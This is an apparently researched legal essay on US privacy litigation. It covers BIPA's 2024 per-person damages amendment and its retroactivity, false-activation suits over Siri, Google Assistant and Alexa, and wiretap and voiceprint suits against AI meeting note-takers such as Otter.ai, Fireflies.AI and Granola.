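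The legislature did not specify whether the limit covered violations from before August 2024. According to Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026), lawyers filed a surge of suits between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. They hoped that suits filed under the old law would keep the old damages, and for a while this seemed to work, as three federal trial judges agreed with them. One of the three, Elaine Bucklo, had initially ruled the opposite way in *Gregg v. Central Transport* because she found that the amendment merely clarified the original Act, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* (2026).

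The Seventh Circuit heard the three cases together as *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad*. Counting 1,500 violations instead of one would have allowed one plaintiff, Clay, to claim up to $7.5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. A judge said at the hearing that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change" (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity*). If a new Illinois law does not specify whether it covers pending cases, courts apply it to them when it is procedural or remedial, meaning that it changes how people enforce their rights. When it is substantive, meaning that it changes the rights and duties themselves, courts apply it only to future conduct.

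On April 1, 2026, the appeals court ruled that the amendment was remedial and applied to pending cases. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) gives the court's two main reasons. The legislature changed section 20 of the Act, which covers damages, but not section 15, which lists companies' duties. The new wording addresses how much a person can recover without changing what a company may do. Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) notes that the court also relied on the *Cothron* majority's remark that damages are discretionary. If judges could always award less, Clay could ask for $7.5 million but was never entitled to it.

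The ruling seems fair to both sides, although "procedural" is an odd word for a change that cuts a person's maximum claim from $7.5 million to $5,000. The amendment did not change companies' duties, and it is hard to believe that any worker used a fingerprint scanner because they were counting on damages for each scan.

The question remained open in the state courts, which do not have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that no Illinois appellate court had yet addressed it. The amendment may also send more cases to state courts. Federal courts generally hear disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports that limiting the plaintiff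 in *Gregg* to one recovery took the claim below that amount. Class actions can also qualify if the members' claims total more than $5 million, which at $1,000 each takes more than 5,000 people. Smaller classes will often have to sue in state court, where they also avoid the federal standing test that Facebook fought over for years.

Part of *Cothron* may also survive. If the amendment changed only the remedy, each scan could still start a new five-year period to sue. Someone a company scanned regularly from 2015 to 2023 could then sue in 2027, but could recover only once. The company would reply that a single recovery implies a single violation, which happened in 2015.

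### The same device under both rules

A hypothetical maker of smart glasses that computed faceprints of 100,000 Illinois bystanders ten times each, without a release from any of them, would have made a million scans.

| | Per scan (*Cothron*) | Per person (2024 amendment) |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that count towards damages | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum at $1,000 each (negligent) | $1 billion | $100 million |
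| Maximum at $5,000 each (reckless or intentional) | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Negligent, and each scan also goes to one outside vendor | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Expected loss with a 10% chance of losing (negligent, no vendor) | $100 million | $10 million |
| Added maximum if the glasses scan everyone once more (negligent, no vendor) | $100 million | $0 |

These are the most a court could award, and settlements are usually lower. If the maker settled at Facebook's rate per person, it would pay about $9.4 million. At BNSF's rate, it would pay about $164 million. BNSF's rate is higher than the per-person maximum for negligence because BNSF settled after a jury had found its conduct reckless or intentional.

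The last row of the table matters most for product design. Under the per-scan rule, every further use of the feature adds to the damages, so a maker that discovers a consent problem has a strong reason to switch the feature off that day. Under the amendment, damages for collection stop growing after the glasses have scanned everybody once. The maker still has some reason to stop, because a jury may find it reckless to continue after a complaint, which would raise the maximum in this example by $400 million. But plaintiffs would have to prove recklessness. A court can also order the company to stop, although usually only after years of litigation.

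The maker would owe nothing under either rule if it never collected the faceprints in the legal sense. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appellate court upheld the dismissal of a suit over face and fingerprint recognition on Apple's phones and computers. The court held that Apple neither possessed nor collected the templates because they stayed on each user's own device. A maker of glasses could try the same design, but the court stressed that users chose to turn the features on and could delete their data, which bystanders cannot do. Keeping the templates on the glasses might also shift liability to the wearer, since BIPA applies to individuals too.

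### Ruinous sums or weak deterrence

Supporters of the amendment can point out that the number of scans is a poor measure of harm. Overstreet described an employer with 100 workers that gets consent forms from 95 of them and lets the other five use a fingerprint time clock for a week before they sign. At four scans a day, this careful employer could owe $100,000. An employer whose 50 workers never signed could owe about $50 million for one year, even if it was only negligent.

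Damages per scan can also be challenged as unconstitutional. A 1919 US Supreme Court decision held that a statutory penalty violates due process if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense". Overstreet thought that damages per scan turned a law meant to protect people into a way of punishing companies.

Counting damages per scan also distorts settlements. In the example of the glasses, a 1% chance of winning $1 billion has an expected value of $10 million, the same as a 10% chance of winning $100 million. A weak suit under the old rule was worth as much as a much stronger one under the new rule if the company had scanned people often enough.

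The case against the amendment is that it weakens deterrence. Illinois set the statutory damages of $1,000 and $5,000 in 2008 and has not raised them. Workers know that they have used a fingerprint scanner, but a bystander will rarely learn that a stranger's glasses computed a faceprint. If only one violation in twenty leads to a payment, the company's expected cost per violation is a twentieth of the statutory sum. Counting each scan made up for this, though crudely, because the increase depended on how often people used the scanner, not on how hard the violation was to detect. Facebook settled for less than a tenth of the statutory minimum when the courts had not yet ruled out damages per scan.

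*Rogers* suggests that companies can still face large damages under the amended law. Kennelly had already calculated the $228 million award per person, so the same jury findings could support the same award today. The risk is greatest when a company scans many people without their consent and there is evidence of recklessness, and much smaller when it scans a few people thousands of times.

The dissenters argued that people lose control of their data only once, a view that suits a time clock better than smart glasses. An employer learns almost nothing from a worker's hundredth fingerprint at the same door that a paper timesheet would not show. But ten face scans in different places can reveal where someone goes, one of the dangers the Ninth Circuit described in the Facebook case. The tenth scan can therefore harm a bystander in a way the first did not. The Illinois legislature wrote its limit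 in response to a fingerprint case but applied it to every kind of biometric data.

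## Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa: suits over accidental recording

Between 2019 and 2021, users of Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa sued over accidental recordings, mainly under wiretap and consumer protection laws. A voice assistant may log an accidental recording but seldom logs who was talking, whereas the companies' computers in the Illinois cases usually logged whose finger or face they had scanned. Outside a settlement, no judge in the three voice assistant cases has certified a class of people on the ground that a device recorded them. Most of the devices were phones and smart speakers, although the Siri case also covered the Apple Watch. Smart glasses use the same kind of trigger, and one of the suits over Meta's glasses also alleges accidental recording.

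### How wake-word detection works

A small speech model on the device detects the wake word. The microphone fills a buffer, a piece of memory that holds the latest moments of sound and constantly overwrites them. The model scores how closely each new stretch of sound matches the wake word. If the score stays below a threshold, the device sends nothing. If the score passes the threshold, the device starts streaming audio to the servers and includes a little of the buffer, a fraction of a second on Alexa devices, so that the servers get the start of the request. A larger model on the servers often checks the match again and can stop the assistant from answering, but by then the device has already sent the audio.

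No threshold sorts every sound correctly, because the scores of real and false wake words overlap. "Alexa" called from the next room over a running tap may score lower than "a Lexus" said right beside the speaker. A better model reduces this overlap but does not remove it. Raising the threshold prevents some false activations but also makes the device miss some real commands.

Suppose a household gives its speaker 240 commands a month. At one threshold for detecting the wake word, the speaker misses 2% of the commands, or about five, and wakes by mistake twice a month. At a stricter threshold, it misses 6%, or about 14, and wakes by mistake once every few months. The maker has a commercial reason to choose the looser threshold, because customers notice missed commands but rarely notice accidental recordings of private conversations. Damages are one way to make the maker take those recordings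 into account.

Judge Robert Lasnik's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises evidence on how often Alexa devices wake by mistake. A device checks for the wake word about 2.4 million times a month, roughly once a second, and wakes by mistake about once in a million checks. That makes two or three false activations a month, in line with the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three. About 1% of all recordings were false activations, and the plaintiffs put the total since Alexa's launch in the hundreds of millions. Amazon's staff had described false activations internally as "exceedingly rare", but the company declined to call them "very rare" in public because most people would eventually experience one.

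Outside tests suggest higher rates. In 2020, researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played 134 hours of television programmes near popular smart speakers. They observed as many as 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words, and on some devices one in ten lasted at least ten seconds. This is a harsher test than an ordinary home, which is quiet for much of the day. PPC Land reports that the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings in 2019 and found that 153 contained no wake phrase. That is about 15%, compared with Amazon's 1%, but the clips Google sent its reviewers may not have been typical.

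### Siri: $95 million and a web page

Fumiko Lopez and other Siri users sued Apple in August 2019. They eventually relied on the federal Wiretap Act, CIPA, common-law privacy claims and breach of contract. A judge dismissed their complaint in February 2021 and let part of a revised version go ahead that September. The two sides signed a *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) on December 31, 2024, before any judge had certified a class. Apple agreed to pay $95 million and continued to deny any wrongdoing.

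The class covered people in the United States who had owned or bought a Siri device since September 2014 and whose private conversations Apple had obtained through an unintended activation. Hardly anyone could document such an event, so claimants only had to swear that it had happened to them. They could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. Fortune (2025), citing court documents, reported that 3% to 5% of those eligible were expected to claim. Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026) gives a lower actual figure of 2.19 million people out of 85.2 million, who received about $8 per device in January 2026.

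The fund comes to about $1.12 per eligible person. Under the federal Wiretap Act, the same people could claim $10,000 each, or $852 billion in total. No judge would award that, and many class members could not have proved that they were recorded. But Facebook paid about 9% of BIPA's minimum damages, while Apple paid about a hundredth of 1% of the Wiretap Act figure. The settlement equaled about two hours of Apple's revenue, which was $391 billion in its 2024 financial year.

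When Judge Jeffrey White of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), he also rejected exclusion requests that two law firms had submitted in bulk, because they did not reliably show what the clients wanted. He found that the firms had given class members misleading information. People who exclude themselves from a settlement keep the right to sue, so a firm that collects thousands of exclusions can threaten a company with thousands of separate claims. An appeal against the settlement ended within two weeks in November 2025, according to ClaimDepot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement*.

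The settlement's conduct terms were modest. Apple had to confirm that it had permanently deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, and publish a web page explaining "Improve Siri", the opt-in setting that lets Apple store users' recordings. Apple had introduced that setting in October 2019, five years before the settlement.

The original complaint also covered members of the buyers' households, but the settlement did not. A partner who had never owned an Apple device could not claim money, but the settlement did not take away their right to sue.

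### Google Assistant: a recording is worth a quarter of a speaker

Users first sued Google in July 2019, two weeks before the Siri suit. Their claims resembled those against Apple but also included fraud and consumer protection. In December 2022 Judge Beth Labson Freeman certified a class only for people who had bought Google's own devices, and only for their claims of breach of contract and unfair competition. She refused to certify classes for people whom Google had recorded through false activations or whose recordings it had shared with human reviewers. By May 2025 the buyers' class had 30 million members, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*.

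Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million, again without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement restored a privacy class, which included members of a user's household, but valued its claims at much less than the buyers' claims. Under the court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*, each claimant's payment depends on points. A buyer gets four points per device for up to three devices and does not have to show that any of them recorded anything. Someone whose private conversation a device recorded by mistake gets one point. Buyers probably get more because the certification ruling let only them go to trial as a class.

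| Estimate | Buyers | Privacy claim only |
|---|---|---|
| Claims administrator, September 2026 | $32–80 per device | $8–20 |
| Final approval, October 2026 | $18–56 per person | $2–10 |

The September figures come from Levine (2026), in *Google Assistant $68M Settlement*, and the October ones from Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*. Freeman approved the deal on October 13, 2026, and about 1.49 million people had claimed. The lawyers get $22.7 million, a third of the fund, plus $1 million in costs, but nobody will be paid until the court enters a final judgment. Google's buyers will probably get more per device than Siri users did, even though Google's settlement is smaller. One likely reason is that Google's buyers had to upload a receipt, while Apple's customers only had to swear an oath. The payment per device is therefore a poor measure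 of how serious the recordings were.

In the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026), Google accepted no terms governing its conduct and expressly declined to provide "any injunctive or prospective relief".

The settlement is worse for household members than it seems. Anyone in the class who did nothing lost the right to sue Google over these recordings. The administrator emailed notices to addresses linked to users' Google accounts, so a partner or flatmate without an account could learn of the settlement only from the account holder, the press or an advertisement. Visitors belong to neither class, so they get no money but keep the right to sue.

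### Alexa: the people who never signed up

The Alexa suit, *Garner v. Amazon*, began in 2021 and has come closest to a decision on whether false activations break the law. Some plaintiffs are registrants, who set up an Alexa device and accepted Amazon's terms, and the others are non-registrants, who live with a device someone else set up. Lasnik dismissed the registrants' wiretap claims early because they had agreed to the recording. They could still argue that Amazon had violated Washington's Consumer Protection Act by deceiving them about what it did with the recordings. Their complaints included Amazon's use of human reviewers, according to *Consumer Protection and Data Privacy Litigation*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the firms leading the case.

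In July 2025 Lasnik certified a class of registrants for the deception claim but refused to certify classes of non-registrants. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reports that the non-registrants had offered no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each of them. Without that number, nobody could calculate their damages. Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to review the registrants' class, partly because it might include people with no standing to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025).

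On March 31, 2026, Lasnik dismissed the registrants' deception claim. Amazon had disclosed during set-up that false activations could happen. Lasnik was willing to assume that the company had misled people for some years about keeping and using the resulting recordings, and about deleting recordings on request. But the plaintiffs could not show that this had harmed them. None of them had tried to delete a recording, no reviewer had listened to their false activations, and there was no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading. Together, the two rulings mean that registrants consented to recording by accepting the terms, even if they never read them, but cannot claim to have been deceived by statements they did not read.

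The non-registrants did better. Amazon argued that its terms also bound "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". Lasnik disagreed, reasoning that using a household appliance does not bind a person to the contract under which someone else bought it. But he dismissed the claim of Michael McNealy, who had bought a device with his wife and let her register it for both of them. Lorlie Tesoriero's claim survived because her husband had set up their device without her involvement. The claims of non-registrants in Florida and Maryland also survived.

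Lasnik distinguished commands from false activations. People who give Alexa a command know that it has to record them to answer, so they consent by speaking. A false activation records talk between people in the same home who were not using any technology. Amazon argued that many of these clips were too short or garbled to count as conversations. Lasnik thought this might be true of some, but that someone would have to review the recordings one by one to tell, an answer that helps individual plaintiffs but makes a class action harder.

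Amazon also argued that accidental recording is not intentional interception under the federal Wiretap Act. Lasnik left the question for trial, but pointed out that Amazon had sold recording devices for people's homes knowing that about 1% of their recordings were false activations. If a jury decides that knowing the error rate amounts to intent, every maker of a device with a wake word will be exposed to similar claims, because they all measure their error rates. The immediate stakes for Amazon are small because only three people remain in the case.

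Lasnik also held that Tesoriero had implicitly consented to any recording made after she sued, because by then she knew about false activations and continued to live with the device. That reasoning could hurt bystanders, since publicity about a device would weaken the claims of the people around it. The argument is weaker for smart glasses, because a passer-by does not choose to live with a stranger's glasses.

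In April 2026 the registrants asked Lasnik to reinstate the deception claim. Amazon opposed the request on May 15, the latest step listed in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

A separate case may cost Amazon more. Alexa's Voice ID feature identifies speakers by their voiceprints, and a federal judge has certified a BIPA class of Illinois residents whose voiceprints Amazon has created since June 2014. As of early October 2026 the case had not settled, and the parties were due to try mediation on October 29, according to Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*. Unlike an accidental recording of a dinner conversation, a voiceprint or a Facebook face template is a stored record that ties a violation to a person.

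### The FTC's order on children's recordings

The FTC pursued Amazon over some of the same practices without needing a class action. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty over Alexa recordings of children. The U.S. Department of Justice, which handled the case in court, alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely by default. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act allows companies to keep such data only as long as reasonably necessary. The department also alleged that Amazon had told users they could delete recordings but on some occasions had failed to delete all of the data.

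More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC, so the $25 million penalty was about $31 per profile. None of the money went to the families, but the order required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine*, to overhaul its deletion practices.

Private plaintiffs and the FTC both alleged that Amazon did not always delete Alexa recordings when asked. In *Garner*, the private suit, this part of the claim failed because no named plaintiff had ever asked for a deletion. As a public enforcer, the FTC did not have to find an injured customer, and it obtained an order that changed the practice. But its main charge was under a children's privacy law, and no equivalent federal statute limits how long Amazon can keep recordings of adults.

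| | Siri | Google Assistant | Alexa (*Garner*) | Alexa (FTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class certified before any settlement | None | Buyers | Registrants, whose claim the judge later dismissed | None needed |
| Money | $95 million | $68 million | None so far | $25 million penalty |
| Required changes | Delete recordings from before October 2019; publish a web page | None | None so far | Delete inactive child accounts; overhaul deletion |

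### Changes that came before the rulings

The companies made their main privacy changes in 2019, before any judge had ruled on the claims.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | Bloomberg reports that Amazon workers listen to Alexa recordings |
| July 10, 2019 | VRT NWS reports the same of Google's contractors |
| July 25, 2019 | First suit against Google |
| July 26, 2019 | The Guardian reports that contractors hear private moments in Siri recordings |
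| Early August 2019 | Apple suspends human review worldwide; Google pauses it in the EU; Amazon lets users opt out |
| August 7, 2019 | Siri suit |
| August 28, 2019 | Apple promises to keep recordings only from users who opt in |
| September 23, 2019 | Google says it will ask users to confirm that they accept human review |
| May 2020 | First ruling on the claims against Google |
| February 2021 | First ruling on the claims against Apple |

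Apple stopped human review several days before anyone sued it over Siri. Its opt-in rule came three weeks after the suit, which may have encouraged it, but a month of embarrassing headlines is enough to explain it. Hamburg's data protection authority had also opened proceedings over Google's reviewers. Lawyers at all three companies could certainly foresee litigation, so the threat of damages may have played some part. The suits themselves added little, and the only new protection in the Siri settlement was the deletion of recordings made before the opt-in rule.

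Google also said in September 2019 that it would let users adjust how easily its speakers woke, and it introduced the setting the following year. But a household member or guest who worried about false activations had to persuade the account holder to change it.

Apple's reason for moving to on-device processing is less clear. In June 2021 it announced that newer iPhones would convert Siri requests to text on the phone by default, and it released the change that September. Apple was being sued over Siri at the time, and the plaintiffs had filed a revised complaint in March. But local processing also made Siri faster and let it handle some requests offline, and Apple had long advertised privacy as a reason to buy its products.

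On-device processing does not always protect a company from damages either. In *Barnett v. Apple*, storing templates on users' own devices protected Apple from BIPA claims. But on wiretap consent for commands addressed to Alexa, Lasnik thought it mattered whether people had agreed to the recording, not whether the device or Amazon's servers made it. On-device processing would still help a maker facing claims like those against Google, because the settlement defined a false activation as one that sent audio to Google's servers.

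### Amazon withdraws a privacy setting

Amazon had offered its own local option, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", to US customers who used Alexa in English on three Echo models. With this setting on, the device turned their speech into text and sent Amazon only the text. In March 2025 Amazon told these customers that the setting would end on March 28, after which it would process their recordings on its servers and then delete them. Amazon explained that its new generative AI features needed the cloud's computing power, and that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the setting.

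Amazon made this change while it was defending *Garner* and subject to the FTC's order. On the face of it, this is strong evidence that neither the suit nor the order had much influence on its design. The small number of users weakens this evidence, since few of them were likely to sue. But if legal threats were moving Amazon towards local processing, it should have promoted the setting, or at least extended it to more devices.

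Amazon had little legal reason to do either. Lasnik had already held that registrants consented to recording by accepting the terms, so Amazon could change where it processed their speech as long as it told them. The FTC's order dealt with children's data and deletion. Neither case penalised Amazon for sending recordings to its servers after proper notice. The expected cost of removing the setting was therefore close to zero, while the new AI features were worth a great deal to Amazon.

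The change matters most for people in the home who aren't the account holder. When the setting was on, a false activation did not send Amazon a recording of their voices. Amazon emailed its customers about the removal, but a partner or guest had no account, so they neither received the email nor controlled the setting. In *Garner*, only the wiretap claims of non-registrants survived, and they must pursue those claims individually.

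## AI note-takers and the wiretap laws

AI note-takers transcribe meetings, label who said what and store the result, so they leave clearer evidence than the accidental recordings in the Alexa suit. Only one person in the meeting needs an account, which makes everyone else a bystander. Since August 2025, people without accounts have sued the makers of Otter.ai, Fireflies.AI and Granola.

### Tape recorder or eavesdropper

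An AI note-taker has something in common with both a tape recorder and a stranger listening to a phone call on another handset. As with a tape recorder, the user switches it on and gets the record of the conversation, in this case a transcript. But the vendor may also receive the conversation and keep it, whereas the company that made a tape recorder hears nothing.

Whether a vendor counts as its customer's tool or as a third party matters most under section 631 of CIPA, which forbids tapping a line, or trying to learn the contents of a message in transit, without everyone's consent. Courts do not treat a party to the conversation as an eavesdropper under this section, and a vendor that counts as its customer's tool shares that protection. A third-party vendor needs consent from everyone. Section 632, which covers recording confidential conversations, applies to the parties too, so there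 a vendor has to argue that its customer did the recording.

The leading case concerns customer service calls. Google sells Cloud Contact Center AI, in which a virtual agent talks to callers first. Misael Ambriz, who had called Verizon, alleged that the software kept recording and analysing the call after a human agent took over, to help that agent. A judge dismissed the complaint in June 2024, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024). The plaintiffs amended it, and in February 2025 the court let the case proceed.

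Google had argued that it merely provided a software tool, like a tape recorder. Judges apply two tests to this argument, according to National Law Review. Under the extension test, a vendor that captures data and stores it for its customer to analyse is part of the customer's equipment. Under the capability test, a vendor that can use the data for its own purposes is a third party, whether or not it has done so. The judge in *Ambriz* chose the capability test, following an earlier ruling, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

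The wording of section 631 gives the capability test some support. One clause forbids learning the contents of a message in transit, and another forbids using what one has learned. If a vendor had to use the data before it counted as an eavesdropper, the two clauses would cover nearly the same conduct. The main objection is that almost every cloud service can technically read what its customers store there, so the test could treat companies as wiretappers even if they never read that data. It is also unclear whether a vendor is still "capable" of using calls if its contracts forbid that use.

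If a court asks whether a vendor actually used customers' conversations for its own purposes, the vendor can protect itself by not training AI models on them. If the court asks only whether the vendor could have used them, that may not help much, and the safest course is to keep the data out of the vendor's reach, for example by transcribing on the user's own device. The second test is better for bystanders, because they cannot check whether a vendor is keeping its promises.

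Other judges in California have let similar claims proceed. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a suit over an AI assistant that takes pizza orders by phone. That November a judge in San Diego adopted the capability test in a suit against Invoca, whose software analyses companies' calls with their customers. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) notes that the Invoca plaintiffs also alleged actual use, so they might have passed the stricter test too.

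In 2026 vendors won on other grounds. In January a federal judge in Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a suit over a RingCentral phone service that transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. The plaintiff had sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts a communications provider acting "in the ordinary course of its business". The judge held that transcription and AI analysis were essential to the service RingCentral sold. Note-taker vendors may find this exemption hard to use, because RingCentral provided the phone service itself, whereas a note-taker listens to a call that Zoom or Microsoft carries. A vendor would also find it harder to describe training its own models as part of transcribing a meeting.

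*Ambriz* has not reached trial. In August 2026 the plaintiffs argued that Google could not rely on consent drawn from its client companies' policies, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). In September Google was still trying to have the third amended complaint dismissed.

### Otter.ai: a visible bot

Otter's Notetaker joins a Google Meet, Zoom or Microsoft Teams meeting as an extra participant and sends the audio to Otter in real time. In February 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, attended a Zoom meeting where another participant was using Notetaker. That August he sued Otter in federal court in California.

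The complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025) describes how little control the other participants have. Otter's bot asks the host for permission only if the host has no Otter account. If the host has linked Otter to the meeting software, the bot may join without asking anyone. Account holders can have Otter notify people before a scheduled meeting, but this setting is off by default. A competitor, Read.ai, lets any participant stop the recording.

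The complaint also quotes Otter's privacy policy, under which the company trains its AI on "de-identified" audio and on transcripts that may contain personal information. In the policy, Otter asks account holders to make sure they have other people's permission. Brewer alleges that nobody told him Otter would keep his words or train on them.

The court combined his case with three others. The joint complaint adds claims under BIPA, because Otter allegedly creates voiceprints and uses them to recognise speakers across meetings, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). Otter replied that it only provides a service to the account holder or host, and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury.

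On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee rejected both arguments for now. She found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury from the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), she treated Otter as a possible third party because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that it kept conversations and used them to develop its own products. Her ruling therefore does little to settle whether a company counts as a third party if it is merely able to use conversations this way.

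The federal wiretap claim, the main CIPA claim and the voiceprint claims survived. Lee dismissed claims that Otter had illegally accessed participants' computers. O'Connell reports in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that Lee let the invasion of privacy claim continue only for a plaintiff who had been on a call with a medical provider, because other plaintiffs had called their meetings "sensitive" without giving enough detail. The plaintiffs can amend most of the dismissed claims, and Lee has not found that Otter broke any law.

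Damages threaten Otter much more than they did Apple or Google. Otter passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in March 2025, according to *Brewer*. At CIPA's $5,000 per violation, 20,000 Californians recorded once each could claim $100 million. Otter has more than 25 million users worldwide, so its bot could have recorded far more than 20,000 people who don't have an account.

The plaintiffs may also find it easier to form a class than Alexa's bystanders did. A transcript with speaker labels shows who spoke and how often Otter recorded them. Otter also emails attendees to encourage them to connect their own accounts, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), so it may have email addresses that could help plaintiffs' lawyers find class members.

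### Fireflies.AI: the voiceprint claim

Fireflies also sends a visible bot into meetings. In November 2025 Katelin Cruz joined an online meeting of Western Illinois Dreamers, a nonprofit group, where another participant had turned on Fireflies through the group's account. A month later she sued Fireflies under BIPA in an Illinois federal court.

Her complaint, *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), is simpler than the one against Otter because her BIPA claim does not depend on who counts as a party to the conversation, whether Fireflies trains on the recordings, or whether participants could see the bot. If Fireflies collected Cruz's voiceprint, it needed a written release from her, and she says she never signed one. She also alleges that the company has no public schedule for destroying voiceprints. Her proposed class covers people in Illinois whose voice data Fireflies collected in the previous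 five years, except those who had agreed to its terms of service.

The voiceprint claims are weakest on proof that voiceprints exist. Cruz relies mainly on Fireflies' advertisement of a "Speaker Recognition" feature and argues that the feature must build a template of each voice. That may be true, but software can also attribute speech by noting which meeting account is talking, or separate the voices in one recording without being able to recognise them in another. The Otter plaintiffs have a stronger case on this point because they allege that the software recognises people across meetings, which suggests a stored template.

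The sums are probably smaller than under CIPA, because each class member could recover only once. A second suit against Fireflies is pending in California. As of mid-August 2026, no court had ruled on the merits in either case, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

### Granola: silent capture

Granola captures audio from the user's microphone and computer speakers instead of sending a bot to the meeting, so it can transcribe every side of a call without appearing in the list of participants. The company promotes this as an advantage: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Users can have Granola post a message in the meeting chat or put a watermark on their video, but both options are off by default.

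A Florida woman named Chamberlain sued Granola in California on July 30, 2026. She never used the product or agreed to its terms, but alleges that another participant's copy of Granola intercepted her Teams or Zoom conversations. She brings claims under the federal Wiretap Act, sections 631 and 632 of CIPA, and a California computer-access law, as well as common-law privacy claims.

Granola states that it does not save audio. This protects against leaks and human review, but it may not defeat the section 631 claim, because that section also covers learning what people say. In O'Connell's words, "Transcription is the interception." The same reasoning could apply to an AI wearable that transcribes speech and immediately deletes the audio, at least if the maker's servers do the transcription and the speech came over a phone or video call.

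Granola also allegedly uses anonymised meeting data from free and business plans to improve its models unless the user opts out, which participants without accounts cannot do. Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that nobody can extract data from a model after training. A settlement could therefore require Granola to delete transcripts, as Facebook deleted face templates, but leave the trained model unchanged.

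Barnes & Thornburg considers the facts worse for Granola than for Otter, because people who see Otter's bot can object or leave. The point is strong, but they can tell only that someone is taking notes, not that a company will keep the transcript and learn from it.

If the federal claim fails, the plaintiff, who lives in Florida, will be left with California claims, which would make a nationwide class much harder to certify. As of August 2026 Granola had not responded on the merits, and in October *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reported no ruling.

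| | Otter.ai | Fireflies.AI | Granola |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it records | Bot joins the meeting | Bot joins the meeting | Captures sound on the user's computer |
| What others see by default | The bot | The bot | Nothing |
| Main laws | Wiretap Act, CIPA, BIPA | BIPA | Wiretap Act, CIPA |
| Alleged use of the data | Training; recognising speakers | Recognising speakers | Training |
| Stage | Main claims survived in August 2026 | Pending, no merits ruling by August 2026 | Filed in July 2026 |

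### Pendants, pins and doctors' visits

A recording pendant or pin resembles Granola more than Otter, since nothing appears on a screen to warn the people it records. Lawyers have been slower to sue over these devices. Three selective surveys, by Farley and Saladrigas (May 2026), Bleicher and Landis (October) and Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (*The Wave Continues to Build*, 2026), cover suits over meeting software, phone systems, email features and medical recording tools, but none against the maker of a pendant or pin. They may have missed smaller suits.

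The cases closest to those over AI wearables concern "ambient AI" tools that listen to a doctor's appointment and write the notes. According to Epstein Becker Green, Jose Saucedo sued a San Diego medical group in November 2025, alleging that it secretly recorded patients, sent the recordings to an outside vendor and falsely noted in their records that they had consented. Like someone wearing an AI pendant, the doctor records a face-to-face conversation with a person who has no account with the vendor.

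Saucedo relies on section 632 and a California law on medical confidentiality. Section 631 fits such a case poorly because it was written for messages travelling over wires. The pendant maker's liability would therefore depend mostly on whether the conversation was confidential.

### What a trial can cost

No note-taker case has reached a jury, but two verdicts from 2025 show what the defendants risk. In the Flo Health case, the period-tracking app contained a ready-made software component from Meta that sent Meta details of users' periods, birth control and sex lives. Before trial, the judge ended the federal wiretap claim because Flo was a party to the communications and had consented to Meta's collection. Only the CIPA claim went to the jury, which unanimously found against Meta.

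The judge refused Meta's request to overturn the verdict. Meta argued that it had received only second-hand copies of what users told the app, but the judge found that it had captured their communications in real time. Meta's terms forbade developers to send it health data, but this did not help because it had accepted the data anyway. The IAPP reports that the judge also considered the information confidential, even though users knew the app was storing it, because they had no reason to expect an outsider to overhear. People in a meeting with a visible bot could similarly argue that they knew a colleague was taking notes but did not expect the vendor to use the notes.

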